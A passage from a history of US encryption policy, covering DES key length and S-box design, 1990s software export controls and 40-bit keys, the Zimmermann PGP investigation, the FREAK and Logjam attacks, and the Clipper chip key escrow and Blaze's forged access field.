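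The most prominent critics, Diffie and Hellman (1977), in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, proposed a machine that would test $10^{12}$ keys a second. It would try every key in

$$\frac{7.2 \times 10^{16}}{10^{12}} = 72{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or 20 hours, and on average would find the right one in half that time.

Nobody is known to have built the machine that Diffie and Hellman proposed. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a smaller one because officials were still describing such attacks as slow and costly. It took 4.5 days on average to find a key, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the bureau's successor. At that rate it could try every key in about nine days, testing some $9 \times 10^{10}$ a second. NIST gives the cost as about $130,000, and Schneier, in *The Legacy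 of DES*, gives it as $220,000; the lower figure probably leaves out labour. The foundation's machine was about a tenth as fast as the proposed one, but it cost only 1 or 2 per cent of what most people at the workshop had expected a slower machine to cost.

The same speeds show how much was at stake in the NSA's bargaining with IBM. The table gives the time needed to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Machine proposed in 1977 | Machine built in 1998 |
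|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's request) | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 56 bits (the compromise) | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 20 hours | 9 days |
| 64 bits (IBM's starting point) | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 7 months | 6 years |

IBM's resistance made each search 256 times as long as the NSA had wanted, but the company also gave up eight bits, which left the search 1/256 as long as it would otherwise have been.

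Most of the scientists whom the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence consulted thought DES, with its 56-bit key, was more than adequate for at least five to ten years. That forecast held, but people kept using DES for much longer. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that researchers at the bureau and the NSA had expected the technology to serve for about thirty years, though George recalled that the evaluators expected a much shorter life and so made no provision for lengthening the key. Diffie (1998) predicted, in the foreword to the foundation's book about its machine, that even proof of the weakness would not outweigh the world's investment in DES equipment.

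Users could strengthen DES by encrypting three times. With two independent keys, an exhaustive search would then take about $2^{112}$ operations, far more than any machine could perform. The government eventually replaced DES with the Advanced Encryption Standard, which it adopted in 2001.

### The substitution tables

Critics also objected to DES's substitution tables, or S-boxes, which had changed after the NSA became involved. They feared that the agency had hidden a "trap door" in them, a flaw that would let it read messages without searching for the key.

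DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds. It splits the block into two halves, and in each round it scrambles one half with part of the key and combines the result with the other half:

$$m_{i+1} = m_{i-1} \oplus f(k_i, m_i).$$

Here $m_{i-1}$ and $m_i$ are the two halves, $k_i$ is the part of the key used in that round, and $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The function $f$ contains eight S-boxes, each a table that replaces six bits with four. Everything else in the cipher is linear, so without the S-boxes an attacker could write the cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. The security of DES therefore depends heavily on the numbers in those tables.

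IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them. Branstad, Gait and Katzke reported for the bureau that participants at a second workshop, in September 1976, questioned a standard based on classified criteria. The participants found the cipher sound as far as they could test it. IBM explained that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it.

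Outsiders worked out the secret more than a decade later. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described an attack that compares pairs of messages. The key hides what goes into each table, but if two inputs $a$ and $b$ are mixed with the same key bits $k$, then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b.$$

The key cancels out when two inputs are compared, so an attacker who chooses two messages with a known difference knows how the inputs to a table differ without knowing the inputs themselves. No table is perfectly even, so some output differences are more likely than others. The attacker links likely differences from round to round into a predicted path, then has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages until one pair follows that path, which reveals bits of the key.

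Differential cryptanalysis broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and it beat exhaustive search for versions with up to fifteen rounds. The full cipher has sixteen rounds and resisted the attack unusually well. Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design the S-boxes, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. It had required that, for any given difference in the input to an S-box, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs should produce the same difference in the output. Other rules forced the attacker's path through as many S-boxes as possible.

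The attacker's best remaining path succeeds with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234, for every two rounds. It has to hold for twelve rounds, so the chance falls to about 1 in $234^6$, or 1 in $1.6 \times 10^{14}$. The latter number matches Biham and Shamir's later estimate of how many chosen messages an attacker would need. The owner of the key would have to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text picked by the attacker, so exhaustive search is far easier. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* notes that tables chosen at random would have been much weaker.

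It is still unclear who deserves the credit. The Senate committee wrote that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, while George said the agency "had to change" them. Coppersmith credits IBM's team and mentions only technical advice from the agency, though he acknowledged having strong opinions about a design he had worked on. He and the NSA agree that the criteria were kept secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

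The critics of 1977 were therefore right that the key was too short, but wrong to suspect sabotage in the tables, which had in fact been improved. They could assess the key with simple arithmetic, whereas judging the tables required knowing about the attack they were meant to resist, which was secret. Someone who learned only about the tables, after 1990, might have wrongly concluded that the NSA had wanted only a strong cipher.

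Both changes served the same policy. Anyone clever enough to find a flaw in the tables could have exploited it, including Soviet codebreakers, whereas only someone who could afford the machine could exploit a short key. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that the aim was a level of encryption that would keep out business competitors and "anyone other than a country with a dedicated effort". Asking who could exploit the remaining weakness is therefore a more useful way for an outsider to judge an agency's help than asking whether the agency made the product stronger. The answer can also change over time, as a short key that took a rich government to exploit in 1977 was within reach of a small non-profit group by 1998.

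Some doubts remain even about the tables. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text. Coppersmith recalled that IBM had only partly guarded against it and could have done better with one stricter rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA was unaware of this attack in the 1970s or knew of it and did not tell IBM.

### What IBM gained

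IBM got its cipher adopted as the federal standard, with the NSA's assurance that it had no known mathematical weakness. Ten of the comments on the draft standard had been complaints that it would put computers not built around 64-bit units at a disadvantage, but the National Bureau of Standards did not change the algorithm. The NSA recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. By 1987 the Defense Department was one of the largest federal customers for DES equipment, and about 20 companies were making it.

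This position was expensive for IBM, which spent $6 million to $10 million on DES up to 1977, while the NSA spent about $460,000. IBM also gave up part of the profit by offering anyone a free licence to make DES equipment for use in the United States, according to a 1976 patent notice that a reader copied out on Schneier's website. It kept its patent rights over equipment made and sold abroad. The secrecy also lost IBM some trust, because the company could not properly answer the trap-door charge until Coppersmith's paper appeared in 1994.

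The Senate committee investigated and rejected a claim that the NSA had forced IBM to shorten the key. On the evidence, the NSA persuaded IBM, but it also had considerable power that it could have used against the company. It could have asked for secrecy orders on IBM's patents, and it advised on export licences for IBM, which sold computers worldwide. IBM "feels itself required to abide by the wishes of the U.S. Government", according to Konheim's textbook account in O'Reilly's *The EFS DES-Cracker*.

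The Senate summary mentions no promise that IBM would get easy exports in return. One commenter on the draft standard pointed out that the government had not yet stated its policy on exporting DES devices. The bureau certified only chips and other hardware because it considered them faster and harder to tamper with. Programmers wrote software versions anyway, starting in 1975, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that these would be much harder to keep from going abroad.

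## Export controls on encryption software, 1990 to 2000

By the early 1990s American companies were building encryption into office programs, and soon afterwards into web browsers. No law limited the strength of the encryption they could sell at home, but they needed the government's permission to sell it abroad. For most of the decade, export licensing kept the encryption in mass-market software weak, often for American customers as well.

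### The licensing system

Encryption products on the State Department's Munitions List faced much stricter export rules than those on the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its study of encryption policy, compares the two sets of rules. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse a licence on general grounds of national interest, and could ignore whether foreign suppliers offered a comparable product. No court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for a refusal, and had to consider foreign availability. It usually reviewed a product only once, and the company could then export it without asking again.

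Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own State Department licence. Officials then gradually moved some products to the Commerce list, including those that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. Products made solely for banking could use encryption of any strength, because security officials wanted to protect the world's financial system. For most other products that kept messages secret, the procedure went like this:

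1. The company described its product to the NSA, often while still designing it, and learned what would have to change.
2. It asked the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling, which would move the product to the Commerce list.
3. The NSA advised on the risk to intelligence, and the State Department decided.
4. If the product stayed on the Munitions List, the company needed a licence for each sale. From September 1994 one approval could cover many customers in agreed countries.

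The State Department sometimes refused products that the NSA was willing to release. When an American bank wanted to use encryption at a branch in China, the department held up the export because of China's human-rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

Most of the bargaining took place before companies applied for a licence, so official figures captured little of it. Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications within weeks. Companies replied that long negotiations came first, and that they never filed the applications the NSA had warned them would fail. Both accounts can be true, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how far the agency changed products. The NSA would not promise a licence for an unfinished product, and the reasons for a refusal could be classified.

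Some firms would give evidence to the Council only in confidence, because they feared that open criticism might count against their next licence application. Companies that sold to the Pentagon also worried about future contracts. These fears do not prove that officials ever punished a critic, but a licensing office with so much discretion could keep firms quiet without threatening anyone. The Council warned against treating the firms' silence as support.

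### The 40-bit bargain

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, negotiated an exception to the export rules with the State Department. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* explains that the exception eased the rules for two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with keys of 40 bits or less. RSA Data Security, founded by the inventors of RSA, owned both ciphers. A mass-market program that used them correctly moved automatically to the Commerce list. To check that a program did so, the State Department sent its maker test data and a random key, then compared the encrypted result with the known answer.

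The bargain also required that users be unable to replace the cipher or lengthen its key. Programs that used public-key cryptography to agree on the 40-bit key could use public keys of at most 512 bits, a limit that later caused separate problems. The department published these terms in a newsletter instead of the official register, so it could change them without public comment.

A 40-bit cipher has 1/65,536 as many keys as DES. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA could easily break any encryption it allowed to be exported.

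Soon amateurs could break it too. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to read an order sent to Netscape's online shop under a made-up name. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the 40-bit key in eight days, after trying a little more than half the possibilities. In January 1996 a student at MIT did the same, also in eight days, with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried every key in

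$$\frac{2^{40}}{830{,}000} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or 15 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES machine of 1998 could have tried them all in 12 seconds.

### One version or two

An American company could legally sell strong encryption at home and a 40-bit version abroad. Writing the second version cost little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two products cost more, especially for software that ran on many kinds of computer. Customers also wanted their offices in different countries to exchange files. American information-technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so few could afford to give up the foreign market to offer stronger encryption at home. Many therefore sold everyone the version that would pass export review.

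Netscape made two versions of its browser, Navigator. The one it sold in boxes in the United States and Canada offered 128-bit encryption. The one it distributed over the internet had to use 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Downloading was much easier than buying a box, and most Americans ended up with the weaker browser. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit component that American customers could replace with a stronger one. The National Research Council expected many of them to keep the weaker component.

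Other firms left encryption out, especially small companies, which had no export lawyers. One firm removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including password protection and identity checks that it could have exported freely. The government even treated an interface that let customers add a cipher as encryption, although the published rules did not mention such interfaces. One large vendor avoided building its software from separate modules because a skilled foreign user might replace the approved cipher with a stronger one.

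The export rules thus hindered the spread of encryption inside the United States, though no American law openly restricted it. The FBI, which wanted to be able to read suspects' messages, told the Council that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products there. Weak encryption abroad also exposed American firms. In one case, intruders copied papers and computer files from a multinational's customer-support office in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, and the export rules made it hard to install encryption there.

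### The Lotus Notes compromise

Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, sold Notes, a program that let office workers share documents and messages. Its American customers had 64-bit keys and its foreign customers had 40-bit keys, which they no longer trusted. In January 1996 Lotus announced a deal with the government. Foreign customers would also get 64-bit keys, but the NSA could obtain 24 bits of each key.

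*Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), a mailing list post, gives Lotus's own description of the method. For each new key, the program picked a random 64-bit number. The international edition then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government and attached the result to the encrypted message. The government, which held the matching private key, could recover those 24 bits and search for the other 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64. An outsider's search would therefore take $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, times as long. At the speed of the MIT student's computer, a full search would take the government 15 days and anyone else about 700,000 years.

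Foreign companies were now much safer from thieves and competitors, but no safer from the United States. Unlike the weakness of the short DES key, the weakness in Notes could be exploited only by someone who held the government's private key. If someone had stolen that key, every foreign customer would have been back to 40-bit protection at once.

Ray Ozzie, who had developed Notes, defended the deal without much enthusiasm. He said the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution" but did not consider it the right one for the long term, according to the IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Lotus published how the scheme worked, so buyers could know what they were getting, and continued to oppose the rules. Kaufman, one of the Notes engineers, explained in a message titled *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*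 that the key stopped at 64 bits because the encryption software they had licensed from another firm allowed nothing longer, not because of a government limit.

### Development outside the United States

The law applied to exports from the United States, so programmers could avoid it by writing encryption elsewhere. OpenBSD, a free operating system project led by Theo de Raadt in Canada, organized all its work this way. According to *Because We Can* (Weeraman, 2026), OpenBSD's version of the Blowfish cipher came from Germany, and volunteers built the releases in Canada, Sweden and Germany. American programmers reportedly crossed into Canada to work on the system, because they could legally bring the results home but could not export work done in the United States.

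Companies could also develop a program without encryption in the United States and sell the source code to a foreign partner, which would add a cipher and sell the finished product. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government to pay Chinese scientists to write new encryption software. In December 1996 the Commerce Department tried to limit such arrangements by requiring Americans to get a licence before giving technical help to foreigners developing controlled encryption, but the rule could not stop foreigners who needed no American help.

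### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

The government used criminal law against an individual programmer. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that brought public-key encryption to ordinary people's e-mail. A Senate bill that year contained a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should let the government obtain the contents of messages. Zimmermann hurried to release PGP before any such demand became law. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, his court statement, explains that he gave the program away so that it would spread too widely to suppress.

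In June 1991 someone posted PGP to Usenet, a system of discussion groups open to readers worldwide. Zimmermann always maintained that he had not put it on the internet, and he had warned users not to take it out of the country. But by 1993 the US Customs Service was investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Arthur reported in the *Independent* that the maximum sentence was 51 months in prison. In November 1994 customs officers detained and questioned Zimmermann at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he returned from a speaking tour. He said they refused his repeated requests for a lawyer.

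The National Research Council thought the government's real worry was the number of people using PGP, since two copies abroad would not harm the NSA but 20 million might. The export rules contained nothing about how many users a program had, so officials could rely only on the broad ban on unlicensed exports.

Zimmermann looked for a way to test the rules. The State Department had allowed the export of the first edition of *Applied Cryptography*, which contained the source code of several ciphers, but had refused to allow the export of a disk with the same code. So Zimmermann had PGP's complete source code printed as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. A buyer abroad could scan the pages and turn the text back into a working program. In *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann reasoned that officials would find it politically difficult to ban the export of something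 that anyone could find in a library.

In January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the book was not subject to export controls. When no answer came, it wrote again to say that it would publish if it heard nothing within ten days. The book came out in March. A year later the department had still not replied, and Zimmermann heard informally that the department could not agree on an answer with the NSA and the Commerce Department.

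On 11 January 1996 prosecutors closed the investigation without charging anyone. The letter and press statement in *Dubois' email announcement of the investigations end* show that the US Attorney's office would not comment on its reasons. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, told the *Wall Street Journal* that nobody should conclude that "the Internet is now free for export". McCullagh (1996) passed the remark on to cryptographers in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*. Because prosecutors did not explain their decision, other programmers had no better idea of what the law allowed.

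The investigation failed to contain PGP, which became the most widely used program of its kind. Zimmermann thought the publicity had helped it spread. The investigation had more effect as a threat. Zimmermann spent three years under suspicion, and in his 1994 preface he left out Hal Finney, an American who had helped write a later version, because American prosecutors could easily have reached Finney. Foreign contributors could safely take public credit for their work.

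### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered officials to move civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list, as industry had long wanted. The move brought few of the usual benefits because much of the munitions regime still applied. Clinton's executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), declared that exporting encryption could harm the country even when foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere. It therefore exempted encryption from the rule that made the Commerce Department consider foreign availability. It also stated that courts could not examine foreign availability without exposing secrets, and it gave the Justice Department a vote on disputed licences.

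The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration set out the new terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which took effect on 30 December. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products after a single review if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products. Key recovery resembled the key escrow that the government was already promoting, and would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Each company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and officials renewed its permission every six months if it was keeping to the plan.

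These terms went beyond ordinary regulation and were much closer to coercion than to an offer. The government used its power over one product to make a company build another, and threatened to withdraw permission to export the existing product if work on the new one fell behind. A company could refuse, but then it had to go back to selling 40-bit encryption abroad or apply for licences case by case.

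In September 1998 Vice President Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products to nearly every country after one review. They no longer needed key-recovery plans, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. Banks, insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in many countries could buy stronger products. The concession on 56 bits came late, in the same year that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine showed DES was no longer safe.

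In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop the limit on key length for most buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell encryption of any key length to foreign individuals and businesses after a technical review, and could usually ship 30 days after applying. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments, but still needed a licence to sell them other products. Authors of free source code could publish it online if they e-mailed the government a copy or the web address. Exports to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained restricted.

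The National Research Council had identified two purposes in the old controls: to slow the spread of strong encryption, and to give the government a view of how commercial products worked and a chance to influence them. The new rules largely abandoned the first purpose, but the NSA and other agencies kept part of the second because companies still had to submit most products for review before selling them abroad.

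### Why the government gave way

Industry argued mainly that the controls hurt American firms without keeping encryption from foreigners. Trusted Information Systems, a computer-security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, by March 1996. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), an industry-sponsored survey, found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) later used that count as the starting point for their own in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*.

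A count of products does not measure their quality. The security company had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products in its survey and had only brochures for the rest. When the National Research Council looked through some of the foreign manuals, it found a British product that accepted a single letter as a key and an Israeli one that accepted no key. American products were not necessarily better. The government's stronger reply was a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Foreign firms sold separate security programs that took extra effort to use, while American firms sold the word processors and office networks that people were already using.

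The estimates of lost business were weaker still, and most came from groups whose members wanted the controls lifted. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993. That year the Business Software Alliance, represented by Ozzie, told Congress that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies, forecast that the industry could lose as much as 30 per cent of $200 billion in computer sales in 2000, or $60 billion, according to a news report circulated by Bridges (1996). That forecast counted the price of entire computer systems. The group put the revenue at risk on encryption products alone at $3 billion to $6 billion.

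A "lost sale" was also hard to identify. A foreign customer who never asked an American firm for a quote might have been put off by the export rules or by the price. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It was confident only of the lowest figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, which it expected to grow.

Industry also worked through Congress. In 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill, at the software companies' request, to loosen the controls, and Senator Patty Murray introduced a companion bill. *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (June 1996) supported another bill. Zimmermann was by then chairman of a company selling PGP. More bills followed in 1999. None of them became law, but each raised the possibility that Congress would set the rules itself if the administration did not relax them. Meanwhile,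 programmers were challenging the controls in court as prior restraints on speech.

The growth of internet commerce was probably the main reason the government relaxed its export controls. The government had always accepted that banks needed strong encryption, and a customer typing a credit-card number into a web page needed it for the same reason. As shopping moved online, officials could no longer separate financial messages from everything else. The order of the concessions fits this explanation. Banks got strong encryption first, online merchants got it in 1998, and the rules of 2000 extended it to nearly everyone. Clinton's 1996 order expressly set aside the argument that similar products were available abroad. That argument had more force by 2000, when American companies feared that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members, and the Commerce Department promised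 to respond if that happened.

### What the delay was worth to the NSA

The controls look less like a failure if their purpose was to delay the spread of encryption. Senior intelligence officials had told the National Research Council that they expected encryption to spread eventually and reduce what they could read, but wanted to postpone this. The Council concluded that the controls had succeeded to some degree, because American companies made over half of the world's information-technology sales and few foreign firms offered programs with good encryption built in. The Department of Commerce (1996), announcing its joint study with the NSA, also reported that export controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the growth of the encryption market.

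Weeraman argues that the controls made no difference to anyone determined to have strong encryption. This is mostly right, since major powers designed their own ciphers and anyone with some technical skill could download PGP. But intelligence agencies also learn a great deal from people who take no special precautions, and what those people encrypt depends largely on the software they already have. A weak default in a popular program could therefore be more useful to the NSA than a ban on a specialist product.

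The number of years the agency gained is harder to estimate. Few Americans encrypted their messages either, although they could legally buy strong products, so indifference must explain part of the slow uptake abroad. The controls did limit mass-market American exports to 40-bit encryption for most of the period between the 1992 bargain and the 2000 rules, during which the web became a mass medium. They also held back common standards that would have made encryption easier to use.

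### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The weak encryption outlasted the rules that had required it. In the 1990s engineers had given the web's security protocol an "export" mode so that foreign browsers could connect to American sites. The mode used the short keys that the 1992 terms allowed, including 512-bit public keys. Hardly anyone needed it after January 2000, but many website operators never switched it off. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that used it against modern browsers.

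In the first, called FREAK, an attacker between a browser and a website, for example on a shared wireless network, alters the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The site replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which several major browsers accepted because of a programming error, even though they had requested a strong one. By 2015 an attacker could rent enough computing power to factor a number of that size in hours. Some sites used the same short key for long periods, so factoring it once could expose many connections.

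In the second attack, Logjam, an attacker tricks the two sides into using Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key with a prime $p$ of only 512 bits. Most of the computation needed to break such an exchange depends only on $p$, and many websites shared the same few primes. An attacker could do that computation once for a common prime and then break individual connections quickly. The fault lay in the protocol, so even a browser without programming errors was vulnerable. Both attacks worked on Americans visiting American websites. Browser makers responded by refusing such short keys, which American companies had not needed to offer for fifteen years.

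## The Clipper chip and government-held keys

Export law could not stop an American company from selling strong encryption to other Americans. In 1992 AT&T announced that it would sell them a device that used strong encryption to protect ordinary telephone calls. The Clinton administration responded in April 1993 by offering the public a chip called Clipper. Its cipher was stronger than DES, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, a form of key escrow.

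### AT&T's encrypted telephone

AT&T's device, the TSD-3600D, plugged in between a telephone and its handset. It turned speech into digital data and encrypted it with DES, using Diffie and Hellman's method to agree on a new key for each call. According to Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, nobody at the time had a practical way to listen in, with or without a warrant. Matt Blaze was then starting his career as a security researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories.

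Officials worried that criminals would use AT&T's DES-encrypted telephone to defeat wiretaps. The National Research Council describes it as the first encrypted telephone marketed by a major corporation, and the government wanted to prevent a mass market in such products. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative to DES, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new model, which sold for over $1,000. AT&T recalled the DES version, which soon disappeared from the market.

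No law required AT&T to do this, and Americans remained free to use any cipher they liked. The administration relied on standards and purchasing instead of asking Congress for a mandate. In February 1994 NIST adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard, although virtually all the written comments were hostile. Federal offices could now specify Clipper when they bought encrypted telephones. Manufacturers could also export Clipper products freely, but had little hope of a licence to export strong encryption without escrow. The government therefore won AT&T's cooperation mostly through commercial incentives, although the company knew how the government could treat a product it disliked.

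Congress had tried to keep the NSA from making this kind of decision. In the mid-1980s the agency announced that it would stop endorsing DES products and promote secret, hardware-based designs, which alarmed banks that had invested in DES. Partly for that reason, a 1987 law made NIST responsible for civilian standards. But NIST still depended on the NSA's expertise, and in 1989 the two agencies agreed to work together on standards, an arrangement that produced Clipper.

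### How the chip worked

Clipper used Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA with an 80-bit key. Skipjack had nearly 17 million ($2^{24}$) times as many possible keys as DES. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 DES-cracking machine would have needed more than 400,000 years to try them all.

The government kept the Skipjack cipher secret and licensed one company, Mykotronx, to make the chips, which were built to resist attempts to read their contents. If the NSA had published Skipjack, programmers could have written their own version without the escrow.

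The escrow worked as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent "unit key", $U$. Two federal agencies each stored one share of it, with $U = U_1 \oplus U_2$. When the shares are random, neither one alone reveals anything about the key.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on an 80-bit session key, used only for that call.
3. The chip produced a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number calculated from the other data to reveal any alteration. The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all the chips.
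4. The chip at the other end tested the checksum and refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid field.

To recover a conversation, police recorded the call and its access field, then decrypted the field with the family key to read the serial number. They presented this number and their legal authority to the two agencies, which each released a share of the unit key. Police combined the shares to form the unit key, used it to decrypt the session key, and decrypted the call with the session key.

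Each chip's unit key never changed, so police who obtained it for one call could decrypt every other recorded call that carried an access field from that chip. Only rules and procedures could limit them to what a court had approved.

### The arguments over escrow

NIST (1994) put the government's case well. It argued that most Americans had very little protection on their telephones and fax machines, and that Clipper would give much more to anyone who chose to use it. Police would keep only the access they already had through lawful wiretaps. NIST added that splitting the keys between agencies would prevent a corrupt official at one agency from releasing them alone.

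Critics asked why criminals would use a cipher that the government had announced it could read. Careful criminals would have avoided it, but many suspects use whatever telephone the shops sell, so the plan could have worked if Clipper had become the usual choice. That required ordinary buyers to accept a product whose main new feature, government access, was of no use to them.

Skipjack's secrecy made that acceptance harder to win. A small panel of civilian experts had examined the algorithm, but other cryptographers had to trust that it was strong, and they remembered that the NSA had argued for a shorter key in DES. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want the chip, since another country's government would hold their keys. The escrow database also put every Clipper user at risk, because a spy who copied both agencies' files could read all their calls instead of having to find each key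 separately, as with ordinary encryption. Those files would become more valuable as the government sold more chips. In a 1994 *Time*/CNN poll, a large majority of Americans opposed Clipper.

### Blaze's forged access field

The NSA helped bring Clipper's best-known technical problem to light. After agency staff briefed Bell Laboratories on the chip, Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin posted a factual summary online with the staff's permission. The NSA then invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him prototype encryption cards for computers. The cards contained Capstone, a chip with the same escrow system as Clipper, and Blaze could send it commands from his own software. The agency agreed to let him publish whatever he found.

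*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze 1994) examined how the chip forced users to send the access field. A receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could test only the checksum, not whether the field contained the session key. This test caught the obvious tricks. The chip rejected a field left over from an earlier session and any field in which Blaze had changed a single bit.

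The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 ($2^{16}$) chance of passing. A user could feed random strings to his own card until it accepted one, then send that string with his message, without knowing the secret family key or how the chip calculated the checksum. The recipient's unmodified device would accept it too. Police who intercepted the message would find a valid checksum, but the serial number and session key would be gibberish.

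Each test took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment, so the search took on average

$$65{,}536 \times 0.038 \text{ s} \approx 2{,}490 \text{ s},$$

or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would need about 42 seconds. Blaze built a program that stored encrypted files this way, and the delay hardly mattered because the search ran in the background.

Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow could do so more easily. The sender left out the access field, and the recipient's chip generated and loaded a valid one of its own. In some standard modes of encryption, this garbled only the first block of the message, so the sender put a dummy block at the front.

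The forgery was much less useful for telephone calls. Each call had a new key, so the search could not begin in advance, and few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection. AT&T's spokesman also said that a Clipper telephone did not let its owner get at the access field, according to a 1994 article archived by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

Blaze's experiment showed that people could use the government's strong cipher and escape the escrow. He had not broken Skipjack or found a way to read anyone's messages. If anything, as he noted, a forged field made its sender safer by removing one route to the key. Later accounts tend to miss this. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, writes that Blaze showed the safeguards "could themselves create security weaknesses". The danger of a stolen key database supports that claim, but Blaze's experiment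 showed a different problem.

Engineers could have repaired the flaw, but each fix had drawbacks. Two-second tests would have stretched the search to 36 hours on one card, but they would have delayed honest callers, and a cheat could buy more cards. A chip that shut down after too many invalid access fields would have let an enemy disable telephones by sending noise down the line. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search to about five years on one card, but the access field had no room for the extra bits. Engineers would have had to redesign much of the system or leave out part of the session key and have police search for the missing part. The NSA planned to discourage the attack in later versions. Frankel and Yung carried out further attacks on Clipper and on rival escrow designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

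Blaze sent the NSA his draft and found its staff "extremely good natured" about it. Relations between the agency and researchers had changed a great deal since the Meyer letter of 1977. When the *New York Times* put the story on its front page, some AT&T executives could not understand why the company's own laboratory would publish the paper, but managers at Bell Laboratories defended Blaze.

### What AT&T got for cooperating

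AT&T was the only company that brought a full Clipper product to market. IBM had benefited much more from cooperating with the NSA on DES, partly because the cipher was published and other firms could build on it. Clipper's cipher was secret and came only on a chip from a single licensed supplier.

Clipper also made encryption more expensive by requiring special hardware, when computers had become fast enough to encrypt in software at almost no extra cost per copy. An encrypted telephone is useful only if the person at the other end has a compatible one, so weak sales made the device less attractive to later buyers. People willing to pay $1,000 for private calls were also probably among those most likely to object to the government holding a key. AT&T had withdrawn the DES model, for which the government held no key, in exchange for an order from one customer.

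Government purchasing worked better where the government was the user. In 1995 a Pentagon order for its new messaging system specified 750,000 Fortezza cards, the renamed version of the card Blaze had tested. Such an order could not, however, make banks and households want the same product.

### From Clipper to key recovery

Officials next tried to make escrow more acceptable to business. In September 1995 NIST held a workshop on letting companies export escrowed software with keys of up to 64 bits, when the usual limit was 40 bits. The government later called such systems "key recovery" and made work on them a condition of some export licences.

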